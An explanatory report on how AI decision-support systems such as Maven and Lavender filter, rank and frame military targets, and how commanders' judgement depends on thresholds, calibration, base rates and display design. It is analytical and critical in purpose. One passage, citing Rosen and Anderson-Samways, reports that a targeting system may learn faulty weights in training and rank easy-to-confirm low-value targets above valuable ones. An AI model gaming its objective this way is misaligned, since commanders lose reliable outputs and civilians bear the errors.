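# How AI decision-support systems can constrain commanders' judgement in targeting and attacks

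## What AI decision-support systems do in targeting, and what is left to the commander

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to collect or analyse data and to give information or recommendations to people who decide on military action. Armed forces use these systems for supply, maintenance and war games as well as combat. Targeting means choosing people, objects or places to attack and matching weapons to them. In this work, the software helps staff find possible targets, rank them and plan strikes. The decision still belongs to a commander, the person with the authority to approve an attack and the legal responsibility that comes with it.

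Decision support is much older than AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A programmer wrote the rule, and the same input always yields the same answer. Machine-learning software can identify a missile without anyone writing down what one looks like. It builds a statistical model from many images that people have labelled "missile", then measures how closely a new image matches. This allows it to do tasks that no one could reduce to a formula, but the grounds for any one output are harder to trace. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support", because calling software "support" assumes that it strengthens the person using it.

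Most public information about these systems concerns only a few of them. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, is the US military's main platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes. Israel's Lavender reportedly rates individuals as suspected members of armed groups, while Israel's Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Ukraine's Delta puts reports from drones, satellites and observers on a shared digital map.

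Maven, the system with the best-documented recent history, began in 2017 as a project to sort through drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 2026 US forces were relying on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in a campaign that struck more than 13,000 targets in its first 38 days. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October 2026.

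### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes these weapons from decision-support systems by who decides on each particular target. People who launch an autonomous weapon decide in advance, and in general terms, what type of target it may attack, in what area and for how many hours. The weapon then attacks whatever its sensors match to that description. With a decision-support system, a person reads the output and decides whether to attack a particular truck or house.

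If an autonomous weapon misclassifies a civilian car as a military vehicle, it attacks the car unless something prevents it. The same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The user's ability to challenge, correct or ignore an output is therefore the main safeguard.

Some systems can either support the decision to fire or make it themselves, depending on the mode. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system fires independently of the operator. Analysts disagree about how to classify such systems. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for separate categories for software that processes intelligence, software that recommends targets, and AI inside weapons. *Defining Autonomy*,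 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, would extend the idea of a weapon system to include the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike.

There is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The US definitions are based mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive that contains these definitions. Decision-support systems have attracted less regulation than autonomous weapons, largely because they seem only to assist a human.

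### The targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle. Official versions, such as NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), differ in detail. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. In real operations, the phases overlap and forces return to earlier ones. To illustrate, suppose that enemy drones are hitting a force every night, and one possible target is a warehouse at the edge of a town.

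**Setting objectives.** Political leaders and senior commanders decide what the attacks should achieve, in this example to reduce the number of drones the enemy can launch. They also set limits, such as a list of protected sites and a level of expected civilian harm above which a more senior officer must approve the attack. AI does little at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun consider serious AI support for high-level intent more an aspiration than a reality, though AI-assisted war games may influence the goals planners choose.

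**Identifying targets and choosing means.** Intelligence analysts look for things whose loss would serve the objective. They produce target nominations, each a proposal to attack a particular person, object or place. AI can now contribute to almost every step of this work. Computer vision picks out vehicles or antennas in drone and satellite images. Data-fusion software combines those detections with radar signals and intercepted communications, so that one map can show a warehouse, the trucks that visit it and a nearby radio. If the possible target is a person, software can compare their movements and contacts with those of people already under suspicion and flag similarities.

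Language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later and do a different job. An unnamed US official cited in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* described them as a conversational layer on top of existing intelligence. The official said that staff give the model a list of possible targets, ask it to prioritise them using information such as where aircraft are, and then review the answer. Klare reports that Maven gained this ability in late 2024 through Anthropic's Claude model, which let users generate target lists by category (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and others.

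Staff must also pick a weapon and estimate what it will do to the surroundings. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. The US Air Force uses Palantir's Target Workbench, which includes optional AI that scans data sources for signs of civilians or civilian infrastructure at risk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* For the warehouse, such a scan might find a bakery's delivery address.

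People still make several decisions in this phase. Analysts judge whether the evidence shows a drone store, ideally through verification, which means checking against evidence other than the output itself. Legal advisers review the case. The commander approves the target, strikes it off the list or sends it back for more work. An Israeli account in the journal *JUSTICE* says that the Israeli military confines AI to the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that people then corroborate the findings and review their legality. That is a real safeguard if the later reviewers check the findings independently. But they can only review what reaches them, and a decision to use force can originate well before the attack.

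How an attack is carried out depends largely on how long the staff have had to prepare. In a planned attack, called deliberate targeting in military doctrine, they have already compiled a file on the target and scheduled the strike. In a time-sensitive attack, called dynamic targeting, the target appears too late for the schedule or may soon be gone, so staff must quickly find it, fix its position, track it, choose a response and engage. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting* covers each kind in its own chapter. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), a revision of 1 May 2026 reinforces the view that dynamic targeting is a process and not a type of mission, and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm.

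AI can keep a target's location up to date during this phase. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Maven can also identify the friendly unit best placed to strike and generate a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" for this and could now go from target to strike package by clicking on one screen. A newer tool uses AI agents, software that carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, and aims to give US commanders fresh target options within seconds (Tucker, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, June 2026).

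Someone still has to decide whether to launch the attack and whether the facts behind its approval still hold. Suppose a van has pulled up at a warehouse approved as a target, and four people are unloading it. That person has to judge whether the four are soldiers and whether anything would be lost by waiting an hour.

**Assessing the result.** Analysts compare images from before and after the strike and report on the damage. AI can help detect destroyed buildings and draft the report. According to Klare, Maven can go through damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. People decide whether the attack achieved its purpose, whether it harmed civilians, and whether to strike again. Speed is particularly risky in this phase because the assessment informs the next round of targeting. If nobody notices that a warehouse hit in the strike held flour, the reasoning that put it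 on the target list may put similar buildings on the next one.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

Many outputs come with a confidence score, a number showing how strongly the system's data support the output. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an imagined example in its opening observations to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In the example, a system gives an "85% confidence prediction" that a vehicle is an enemy tank and advises striking it with long-range artillery.

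A confidence score of 85% can be read as the probability that an output is correct only if someone has tested the system in similar conditions and found that about 85 in every 100 outputs with that score were correct. Otherwise, the score measures how well the data fit the model, and a good decoy fits the model very well. The score also applies only to the question that the designers posed. If the system gives 85% for a vehicle being a tank, that figure does not indicate who is standing next to it.

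A threshold is the score above which the software displays an output or treats it as a target nomination. Suppose a system scores a thousand buildings in the town, and 40 score above 0.9 while 200 score above 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 produces five times as many nominations without any new information about the town, and the extra 160 have weaker support in the data than the original 40. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore made a kind of targeting decision, perhaps months before the attack and somewhere else. Blanchard and Bruun argue more generally that these systems can move some decisions about targets back to the design and development stages.

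### From a human in the loop to deliberate judgement

Officials usually answer these worries by pointing to the "human in the loop", meaning that no attack goes ahead until a person approves it. A person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, but attacks can go ahead without their approval. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, CNN reported.

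The phrase has critics on the military side too. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects that it implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack, and prefers the term human judgement. Official policy mostly does the same. The U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, compares this with Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three phrases rely heavily on the word "appropriate", and an inspector could not learn from any of them what to look for.

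Approval of each attack may not remain the norm. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and summarised by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on the company blog of SoftwareSeni, interprets the change as a move from approving engagements to supervising them with a veto. That interpretation deserves caution because, according to the same post, the Pentagon has not released the text.

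Deliberate judgement is a more demanding idea than presence in a loop. It means weighing the facts, doubts, alternatives and consequences of an attack before deciding, with a real possibility of deciding otherwise. No one can watch a commander weigh things, but it is possible to observe whether four conditions for it hold:

- Access to the relevant facts: the commander, or staff who answer to the commander, can open the images and reports behind a nomination and check them against another source.
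- Time: the interval between nomination and decision is long enough to do that checking and think about the result.
- A real alternative: the commander has some other course to consider, such as a different weapon, a later hour, more surveillance or no attack.
- Power to refuse: the commander can reject the nomination without penalty, and the rejection stops the attack.

Most of these conditions follow what the ICRC asks for, which is that users can understand, challenge and cross-check outputs, take time to deliberate, and disregard outputs where appropriate. The condition about alternatives responds to Holland Michel's warning that when one system merges steps that used to involve separate people, the human role may shrink to approving or rejecting a single finished plan.

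In the warehouse example, the screen shows a score of 0.91, a recommended bomb and an estimate of two civilian casualties. The commander presses a button to approve, and the log correctly records a human decision. But the newest image may be six weeks old, with nothing on the screen to show it. Thirty more nominations may be waiting. The software may have offered only one plan, and the commander may have to explain a refusal in writing but not an approval. A commander can therefore keep the formal authority to decide while losing some of the conditions that make the decision a judgement.

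### The commander without AI

Commanders who have no AI also decide in a hurry, on poor information and with biases of their own. Staff officers have always filtered what reaches the commander, and a paper map can be as out of date as a database. After a US missile killed more than 170 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, officials blamed human error, saying intelligence maps had not recorded that a former military building had become a school. Klare considers it unclear whether AI played any part. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes flawed intelligence and the fog of war as more likely causes than AI.

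Better software might have helped in such a case. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to assess information from all available sources, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed systems may make this easier. Much of the useful information is in unstructured text, which staff can hardly work through by hand at the pace of operations. Blanchard and Bruun add that freeing people from manual review gives them a chance to do higher-order thinking.

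A fair comparison is with the same commander and staff on the same night without the software, rather than with an ideal judge who has every fact and no deadline. The comparison also has to consider each of the conditions for good judgement separately, because a system can improve one and worsen another. A system that finds a bakery's address in a database gives the commander more facts, but if it also delivers thirty more target nominations in the same hour, it leaves less time to consider each one.

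## How the system selects what the commander sees

Before a commander sees anything on the screen, software collects sensor data, labels what it finds, merges reports that seem to concern the same thing, drops whatever scores below a threshold, ranks the rest and displays the top of the list. Each step loses information, which can include details a commander needs, such as the address of a bakery. There is usually a good reason for the loss, since nobody could look at everything, but it harms the commander's judgement most when nothing shows that information is missing.

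In an invented example of these losses, a system watching the town with the warehouse makes 400 detections overnight of vehicles, buildings and people that might be connected to the enemy's drones. Sixty score above the threshold. The screen displays ten of those in order of priority, each with a score and a recommended strike.

### From sensor to screen

What the commander sees depends first on what data the force collects. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has gained more since. Defense One (2026) reports that Maven cross-references open sources with closed ones, such as Defense Intelligence Agency databases, to find potential targets.

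Even 179 sources leave gaps. A drone films roofs and streets but not rooms, and Holland Michel points out in a report for the ICRC that if a sensor cannot detect hidden objects, their absence from its data does not prove that they are not there. Some remote sensors send back only the footage in which their software has found something relevant, because radio links are limited and open to attack. Staff at headquarters therefore cannot check what the software passed over. A map of where and when the sensors had looked would reveal these gaps, but on a map of detections an empty street looks the same as an unwatched one.

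A computer-vision model then labels objects using categories that its designers chose. If the only choices are "military truck" and "civilian truck", a lorry that carries flour on weekdays and drone parts on Saturdays has to be labelled as one or the other. Other labels rest on assumptions about what the data mean, and Holland Michel gives the example of telephone contact. The number of calls between two phones is a fact, but inferring that the owners work together requires assuming that the calls indicate such a link and that nobody else uses the phones. Based on location and phone use, an American analysis system called SKYNET gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to al-Qaeda, higher than it gave many actual members. A reporter who covers an armed group may well visit the same places and speak to the same people as its fighters.

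The label "probable member" is much harder for a commander to dispute than the lorry's label, because there is no picture to check it against and it depends on an assumption hidden in the model.

The system then merges detections that appear to concern the same thing. Suppose drone video shows the lorry at the warehouse, a phone linked to an enemy unit registers nearby, and an intelligence report from the day before mentions drone parts at that address. The screen shows these as one object with three sources, which looks like strong corroboration. But the analyst who wrote the report may have relied on the same phone. The phone's position may also be accurate only to within 100 metres, as were many of the coordinates US forces used for strikes early in the Iraq War. In a town, a circle of that size covers dozens of buildings. Combining sources that each contain errors can increase the total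 uncertainty, but the merged icon still marks one exact point. The commander can notice these problems only if the display keeps the sources separate and shows how precise each one is.

The threshold removes 340 of the 400 detections. Most of the 340 are probably parked cars and delivery vans, but which detections are removed depends on what the score measures. Holland Michel describes systems that show only those vehicles whose behaviour matches a pattern "relevant" to the decision-maker. In a hunt for drone stores, relevance means resemblance to a drone store. A baker's van that calls at the warehouse every morning therefore gets a very low score and is not shown, although it is good evidence that civilians use the building. Unless the designers have provided another way to show such evidence, a filter for enemy activity will tend to remove the signs of civilian life. Even a commander who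 asks what the threshold is will be unlikely to ask about a van that nobody at headquarters has heard of.

Sixty detections remain, and the screen has room for ten. To rank them, someone has to assign numbers to qualities such as military importance. Suppose one target scores 9 for importance and 3 for ease of attack, while another scores 6 and 9. If both qualities count equally, the averages are 6 and 7.5, and the second target ranks higher. If importance counts for three-quarters of the total, the results are 7.5 and 6.75, and the first target ranks higher, even though the information about both targets is the same.

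A system can also learn faulty weights that nobody chose. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that developers may reward slightly the wrong thing in training, so that a system learns to rank low-value targets that are easy to confirm above more valuable ones. They infer this risk from experiments with AI models and do not report a case from the field. A commander would see the order of the targets on the list, but probably not the weights or how narrowly other targets missed being shown.

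Finally, the system displays its results. Maven draws yellow boxes around potential targets and outlines friendly forces and no-strike sites, such as schools and hospitals, in blue. A map like this is far easier to grasp than a list of coordinates, but a poor display can lead users to miss or misread good data. Holland Michel cites confusing interfaces as a contributing cause of the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air 655, a civilian airliner, by a US warship. The crew had access to transponder data that identified the aircraft as civilian.

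Some commanders may not think of the picture on their screen as an AI output. The news site Hvylya quotes Joe O'Callaghan, who directs AI work at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as saying that every commander now uses the AI. O'Callaghan said that some deny it, but that when they are asked what they are looking at on screen, "it's the AI". O'Callaghan is not a neutral source, but if the remark is partly right, some users do not know there is a selection to question.

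### The ten targets and the other 390 detections

The commander in the example can refuse any of the ten targets, but the screen offers no way to ask about the other 390 detections. Of these, 340 fell below the threshold and 50 ranked too low to be shown.

Suppose that 20 of the 400 are drone stores and that six of these are among the ten on display. A careful commander approves the six and rejects the four that are not. The remaining 14 stores are still in use, although the commander never decided to leave them out. The log records only a 40% refusal rate and no mistakes, which looks like vigorous human control. It also does not show that something among the 390 not displayed, such as the baker's van, bore directly on one of the ten.

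Other facts are missing even from the 390. Suppose a doctor has opened a clinic on the upper floor of one of the ten buildings and no source records it. The building has no blue outline, just as it would if someone had searched it yesterday and found no clinic. The display therefore makes a lack of information look like a confirmed absence. Holland Michel counts this kind of uncertainty, about whether something exists that the data do not show, among those that may be very difficult or impossible to convey.

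Recorded information may still not reach the people carrying out an attack. In 2015, a US aircraft attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Operators had failed to load a list of sites to spare into the aircraft's guidance system, which contributed to the hospital being mistaken for a Taliban compound. Information can also be missing from the records, as at Minab, where the intelligence maps did not show the school, according to the officials. Both kinds of gap can occur without AI.

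### Omission, framing and restricted options

How much an omission matters depends partly on whether anyone involved knows the missing fact and thinks to use it. In June 2015, an air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. The software had estimated low civilian harm because its model did not account for the explosives in the building also going off. The planners knew the building was a bomb factory, but the low estimate still went forward. According to Holland Michel, a military official remarked during the investigation that this knowledge should have made it unreasonable to assume the estimate was accurate.

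The way the system presents an object also affects how people judge it. An analyst looking at a raw image has to work out what the object is. If a yellow box already marks the object, the analyst starts with a provisional answer and looks for a reason to disagree. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes an online demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed how Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow. That sequence treats the object as a threat from the start, and the later steps concern how to respond.

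The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) describes how a system that analyses how people walk or behave may wrongly label a civilian with a disability a potential threat if its training data included nobody who moves like them. Users are likely to miss the error when the label matches what they already expect. The label has no legal force, but it can affect how a decision-maker classifies the person under the law.

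People tend to overestimate how common something is when examples of it are easy to find. If past users searched one district more than the others, a search tool may display more threats there. An operator may then conclude that the district is more dangerous and search it again, which may lead the tool to display even more threats there.

People also mislabel objects without software. In Gaza in December 2008, decision-makers approved an air strike on civilians carrying oxygen tanks, which they had mistaken for rockets. But a colleague who says "those might be rockets" conveys doubt along with the suggestion, whereas a standard yellow box looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak, unless the designers have made it vary.

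Maven lets people check the labels, and CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of rigour or quality of judgement. Its supporting figures cover speed and the number of staff, but not how often reviewers overturn a label, which would test that conclusion more directly.

The set of options a system presents can narrow the commander's decision even when the system has labelled the target correctly. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detected target and compares the aircraft or other forces that could strike it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The comparison covers only ways of attacking, and waiting doesn't fit naturally into it because it has no time to strike. The demonstrations may not represent every screen that commanders use, but the problem is general. Holland Michel warns that when software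 takes over the search for options or their evaluation, users lose some of their understanding of what else they could do.

Suppose four people are unloading the van at the warehouse. The staff think there is a nine-in-ten chance that the drones will still be there in an hour, and that the four people will almost certainly have left by then. Waiting would then mean a one-in-ten risk of losing the target, but would probably spare four lives. These numbers are guesses, but nobody has a reason to make them when the screen lists three aircraft and no option to delay.

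Designers could include not attacking among the options a system presents. Holland Michel mentions the possibility of a system that recommends holding back. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined case in which a target is about to move and an analyst asks for new options using only the forces already in the area. The system shows that the available weapon has a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. This makes the case for not attacking easier to see, because the officers can weigh the target's escape against the greater risk to civilians.

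### Whether the decision begins before the commander arrives

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A person still authorises the use of force, but the system has already framed the choice. They therefore reject the idea that a system preserves human judgement as long as it shapes decisions without carrying them out.

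Staff officers also filter and frame information, but they differ from software in ways that do not all favour the human. A commander can ask a staff officer what was left out, and the officer may remember a doubt that never made it into the briefing. If every headquarters uses the same software, it can also produce the same omission everywhere, whereas ten separate staffs would probably miss different things. But software can store all 400 detections with their scores, while no one records what a tired analyst failed to notice. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that discard or hide what they reject, and less to those that let staff review the rejects, provided that someone has time to do it.

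### Civilian services that depend on one another

Selection is especially difficult when the harm from an attack spreads from one place to another. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, a post on an ICRC blog, examines this problem for urban infrastructure. Citing the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, Geairon argues that the worst consequences of attacks on infrastructure come from the long disruption afterwards rather than the first strike. Power cuts interrupt the water supply and the work of hospitals, and damaged roads cut people off from food.

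Geairon's main example is an electrical substation that serves military users as well as homes, hospitals and pumping stations. Without a model, planners would know that an attack might cause a blackout, but they could say little about how long it would last or how far it would spread. A model of the grid can estimate how long the power would be off, which districts would be affected, and what the consequences would be for water and hospitals. This lets the commander see harm that would otherwise have been hard to foresee in the time available.

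The weakness is in the connections missing from the model. People in wartime cities get by with improvised repairs, substitute networks and informal routes, which datasets often miss. To extend the invented example, suppose that the town's hospital has a generator. The database lists the hospital as having backup power, so a simulation of a three-day blackout shows it working normally. But the generator has fuel for only one day, and new fuel comes along a farm track past the warehouse because the main road is closed. The map could show every one of these objects in the right place, with the right label, and still not show that the hospital depends on the track. That dependence may have begun only last month.

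Slow and diffuse harm is also difficult to represent. A strike near a school may interrupt lessons for months and deprive the neighbourhood of a shelter or meeting place. Geairon expects analyses that focus on immediately measurable indicators to underestimate such effects. Missing data can also make an attack look more harmful than it is, for example when the model omits an improvised repair that shortens a blackout. But any harm the model omits is missing from the total, and a commander is less likely to question a total that is precise. A commander who reads "effect on water unknown" in a planner's note might ask for more work, but might accept "1,200 households without water for six hours" as complete.

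Armed forces publish little about the models they use, so Geairon reasons partly by analogy with civilian tools for power grids and disaster planning. Geairon explains how these models can mislead but does not measure how often they do.

### What fused data can add, and what the screen would have to show

Without the software, the staff would probably have missed most of the 400 detections. CSIS recounts that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, has said that staff spent about 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it.

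In the invented example, if analysts working by eye had found 40 of the 400, their commander could not have questioned the other 360 either, and no list of them would have existed. Maven also shows civilian populations on the same map as friendly forces and their weapons. A staff that sees all of these together may well notice a threat or a family that it would otherwise have missed.

But the commander gets this benefit only if the screen shows more than targets. The system would have to show evidence of civilians even when it scores below the threshold for military relevance, so that the baker's van appears beside the warehouse. It would have to give the full count (ten shown, 60 above the threshold, 400 detected) and let staff open the rest. When it merges several reports into one object, it would have to list each source and its date. Its options would have to include waiting and further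 surveillance. A model of the power grid would have to mark the connections that nobody has checked, such as the hospital's fuel supply.

Blank spaces would also need an explanation. In the case of the clinic, the example's display treats three different situations alike:

| What the staff know | What the example's screen shows | What would tell the cases apart |
|---|---|---|
| Someone searched the building on Tuesday and found no clinic | No mark | "No clinic found: search, Tuesday" |
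| Nobody has checked for a clinic | No mark | "Not checked" |
| Drones have filmed the building only from outside | No mark | "Exterior only: use of rooms unknown" |

Holland Michel notes that dense information about uncertainty can overload decision-makers and make their decisions worse, although leaving it out can also lead to a bad decision. A commander would probably not read thirty caveats beside every target. One compromise would be to show only the gaps that bear on the ten displayed targets. The unrecorded clinic would still be missing from the map, but the commander would know that nobody had looked for one. An analyst could also examine a random sample of the other 390 detections. Finding two drone stores in a sample of 39 would suggest about 20 among the 390, with a wide margin of error, and would be a good reason to review the threshold.

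## Why outputs are hard to verify or dispute

Even with that fuller display, including its dates and "not checked" labels, the commander has to judge whether the warehouse at the top of the list is a drone store, and an officer who doubts that it is needs a way to challenge the identification. An output is contestable if its user can find the grounds for it, challenge them and have the challenge change the result.

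Five obstacles can make an output hard to verify or dispute. The model's workings may be opaque. The record of where and when the source data was collected may be lost. The system's confidence score may not match how often such outputs are right. The force may never learn after a strike whether the output was right. The person checking may have only the data that the system used. Removing one obstacle leaves the others in place. For example, a fully transparent program can still run on a ten-year-old database entry.

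### Workings that nobody can follow

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two ways a system can be opaque. It is opaque in practice if people could understand it but its users cannot. Users may lack the training, the model may have too many internal connections to trace, or developers may retrain it so often that reviews can't keep up. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, including its developers. Wood and Rebera consider virtually all systems that learn from large datasets opaque in both ways.

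An officer who doubts a learned model's output sees only the input image and a score, such as 0.91 that a warehouse is a drone store. The score might be high because the warehouse has a blue tarpaulin on its roof, as many drone stores in the training images happened to. A technician could test this by painting out the tarpaulin in the image and running the model again, but nothing in the output would lead anyone to suspect the tarpaulin.

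Opacity does less harm when a person can see directly whether the system's output is correct. Wood and Rebera imagine a system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator looks at the video, sees no weapon and dismisses the alert without learning why the system was wrong. An operator cannot check a label such as "probable member" in the same way.

### Sources without an origin or a date

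RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes how software has to convert reports from different sources into common formats before it can combine them. Suppose an informant said in March that a cousin had seen drone parts "somewhere near the flour market", and the database records this as a point on the map with the category "drone storage". Unless the format has fields for them, the record omits the month, the uncertainty about the location and the fact that the cousin, not the informant, saw the parts.

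In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that integrated interfaces make it hard for operators to question the origin and quality of data. An outdated entry moves through the system as easily as a new one. The paper cites a former US Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who alleges that records of facilities went years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years. Software did not cause this alleged neglect, but operators cannot see it when a display omits dates.

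Secrecy can also make outputs hard to verify. An agency that protects its informants may pass on a report marked only "reliable source", so the officer using it cannot tell whether a second report came from the same informant. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, adds that armed forces often keep the training data secret too, which prevents outside checks. Some of that data may come from another AI model whose workings are also opaque.

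Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a system that produces ready-made target profiles deprives the approver of the context needed to judge them, while a system that only presents information does not. This distinction seems too sharp. A profile that linked every statement to a dated report would keep much of the context, and a system that only presents information, such as a bare map, can hide just as much as a profile.

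### Scores that do not match how often they are right

A score works as a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. The way image classifiers compute their scores does not by itself ensure calibration.

Models commonly calculate their scores by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the raw outputs for a lorry are 2 for "military truck" and 0 for "civilian truck". Then *e*² is about 7.4 and *e*⁰ is 1, so the score for "military truck" is 7.4 divided by 8.4, or 88%. If training had made the raw outputs twice as large, 4 and 0, the score for the same picture would be 98%. The two scores would add up to 100% even if the picture showed a school bus. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that such scores satisfy the basic rules of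 probability but are not guaranteed to be well calibrated.

Developers can calibrate a model's confidence scores by comparing them with known answers and rescaling or shifting the scores. But according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, calibration often fails when a detector is used in a new setting, and the error can differ by object type, size and region. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports overconfidence in models for satellite imagery after researchers artificially degraded the images. Artificial degradation only approximates the effects of smoke, rubble and fresh camouflage, so the size of the problem in a war zone is still unknown.

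A system's average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy in some settings. Suppose outputs with a score of 0.9 are right 97% of the time in open country but only 60% of the time in towns. If four-fifths of the test images show open country, the overall figure is about 90%, which matches the score, and the system passes. But a commander assessing a warehouse in a town should use the 60% figure.

Even a calibrated score gives little indication of how many real targets a threshold discards. If 10,000 buildings in a province each have a calibrated score of 1%, about 100 of them are drone stores. If the province has 150 stores in all, a staff that ignores every building scored at 1% misses about two-thirds of them. *E-valuator* (2025) gives a similar toy example, in which rejecting only cases with a calibrated score of 1% or less does not keep wrongful rejections below 1%.

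### What a flag means when most people are civilians

The most common misreading of a system's accuracy concerns the direction of a probability. A developer can measure how often the system flags a person who is a fighter. The commander needs to know how often a flagged person is a fighter. Bayes' rule connects the two. With the vertical bar read as "given", it is:

P(fighter | flag) = P(flag | fighter) × P(fighter) ÷ [P(flag | fighter) × P(fighter) + P(flag | other) × P(other)]

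In an example with invented numbers, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The system correctly flags 90% of the fighters (27,000 people) and wrongly flags 5% of the other adults (48,500 people). Of the 75,500 people flagged, only about 36% are fighters.

The system has still classified about 95% of the population correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. Most of the flags are wrong because other people outnumber fighters 32 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. Cutting that error rate from 5% to 0.3% reduces the wrong flags to 2,910 and raises the share of flagged people who are fighters to about 90%.

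"Error rate" is therefore ambiguous. In the first version of the example, it could mean the 5% of non-fighters whom the system flags or the 64% of flags that are wrong. The Lieber Institute relays an error rate of 10% from press reports about Lavender, but that figure is hard to use without knowing which meaning applies.

The share of flagged people who are fighters also depends on where the force uses the system. In a district where only 1% of adults are fighters, the version that wrongly flags 5% of civilians would be right about 15% of the time when it flags someone. Among people in a trench, 90% of them fighters, it would be right more than 99% of the time. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows the same effect in software that detects AI-written essays, where the chance that a positive result is correct rises from about 16% to 95% solely because such essays become more common. In a war, the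 number of fighters is also an estimate. If the territory has 15,000 fighters rather than 30,000, the share of flagged people who are fighters falls from 36% to about 22%, without any change on the operator's screen.

Radar engineers face the same problem. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) points out that conventional analysis gives the chance of a signal when a target is present, although it would be more useful to know the chance that a target is present when there is a signal. The paper uses Bayes' rule to update this second estimate with each new measurement.

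In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) uses the term "proxy features" for signs that tend to go with membership of an armed group but do not themselves make anyone a target. Examples in media reports about Israel's systems include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones. Each sign is weak evidence alone but stronger in combination with others, so combining them seems to make outputs easier to verify.

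Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, calculates how easily coincidences accumulate. Suppose a system watches 1,000 features, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them. That person would almost certainly not match 15 features named in advance, but in a city of a million innocent people, about 226 would match at least 15 of the 1,000. If the system also correctly flagged 27,000 fighters, 226 mistakes would be a very good result. But if it were searching for 20 commanders and found 18, the same 226 mistakes would mean that a flagged person had a 7% chance of being a commander.

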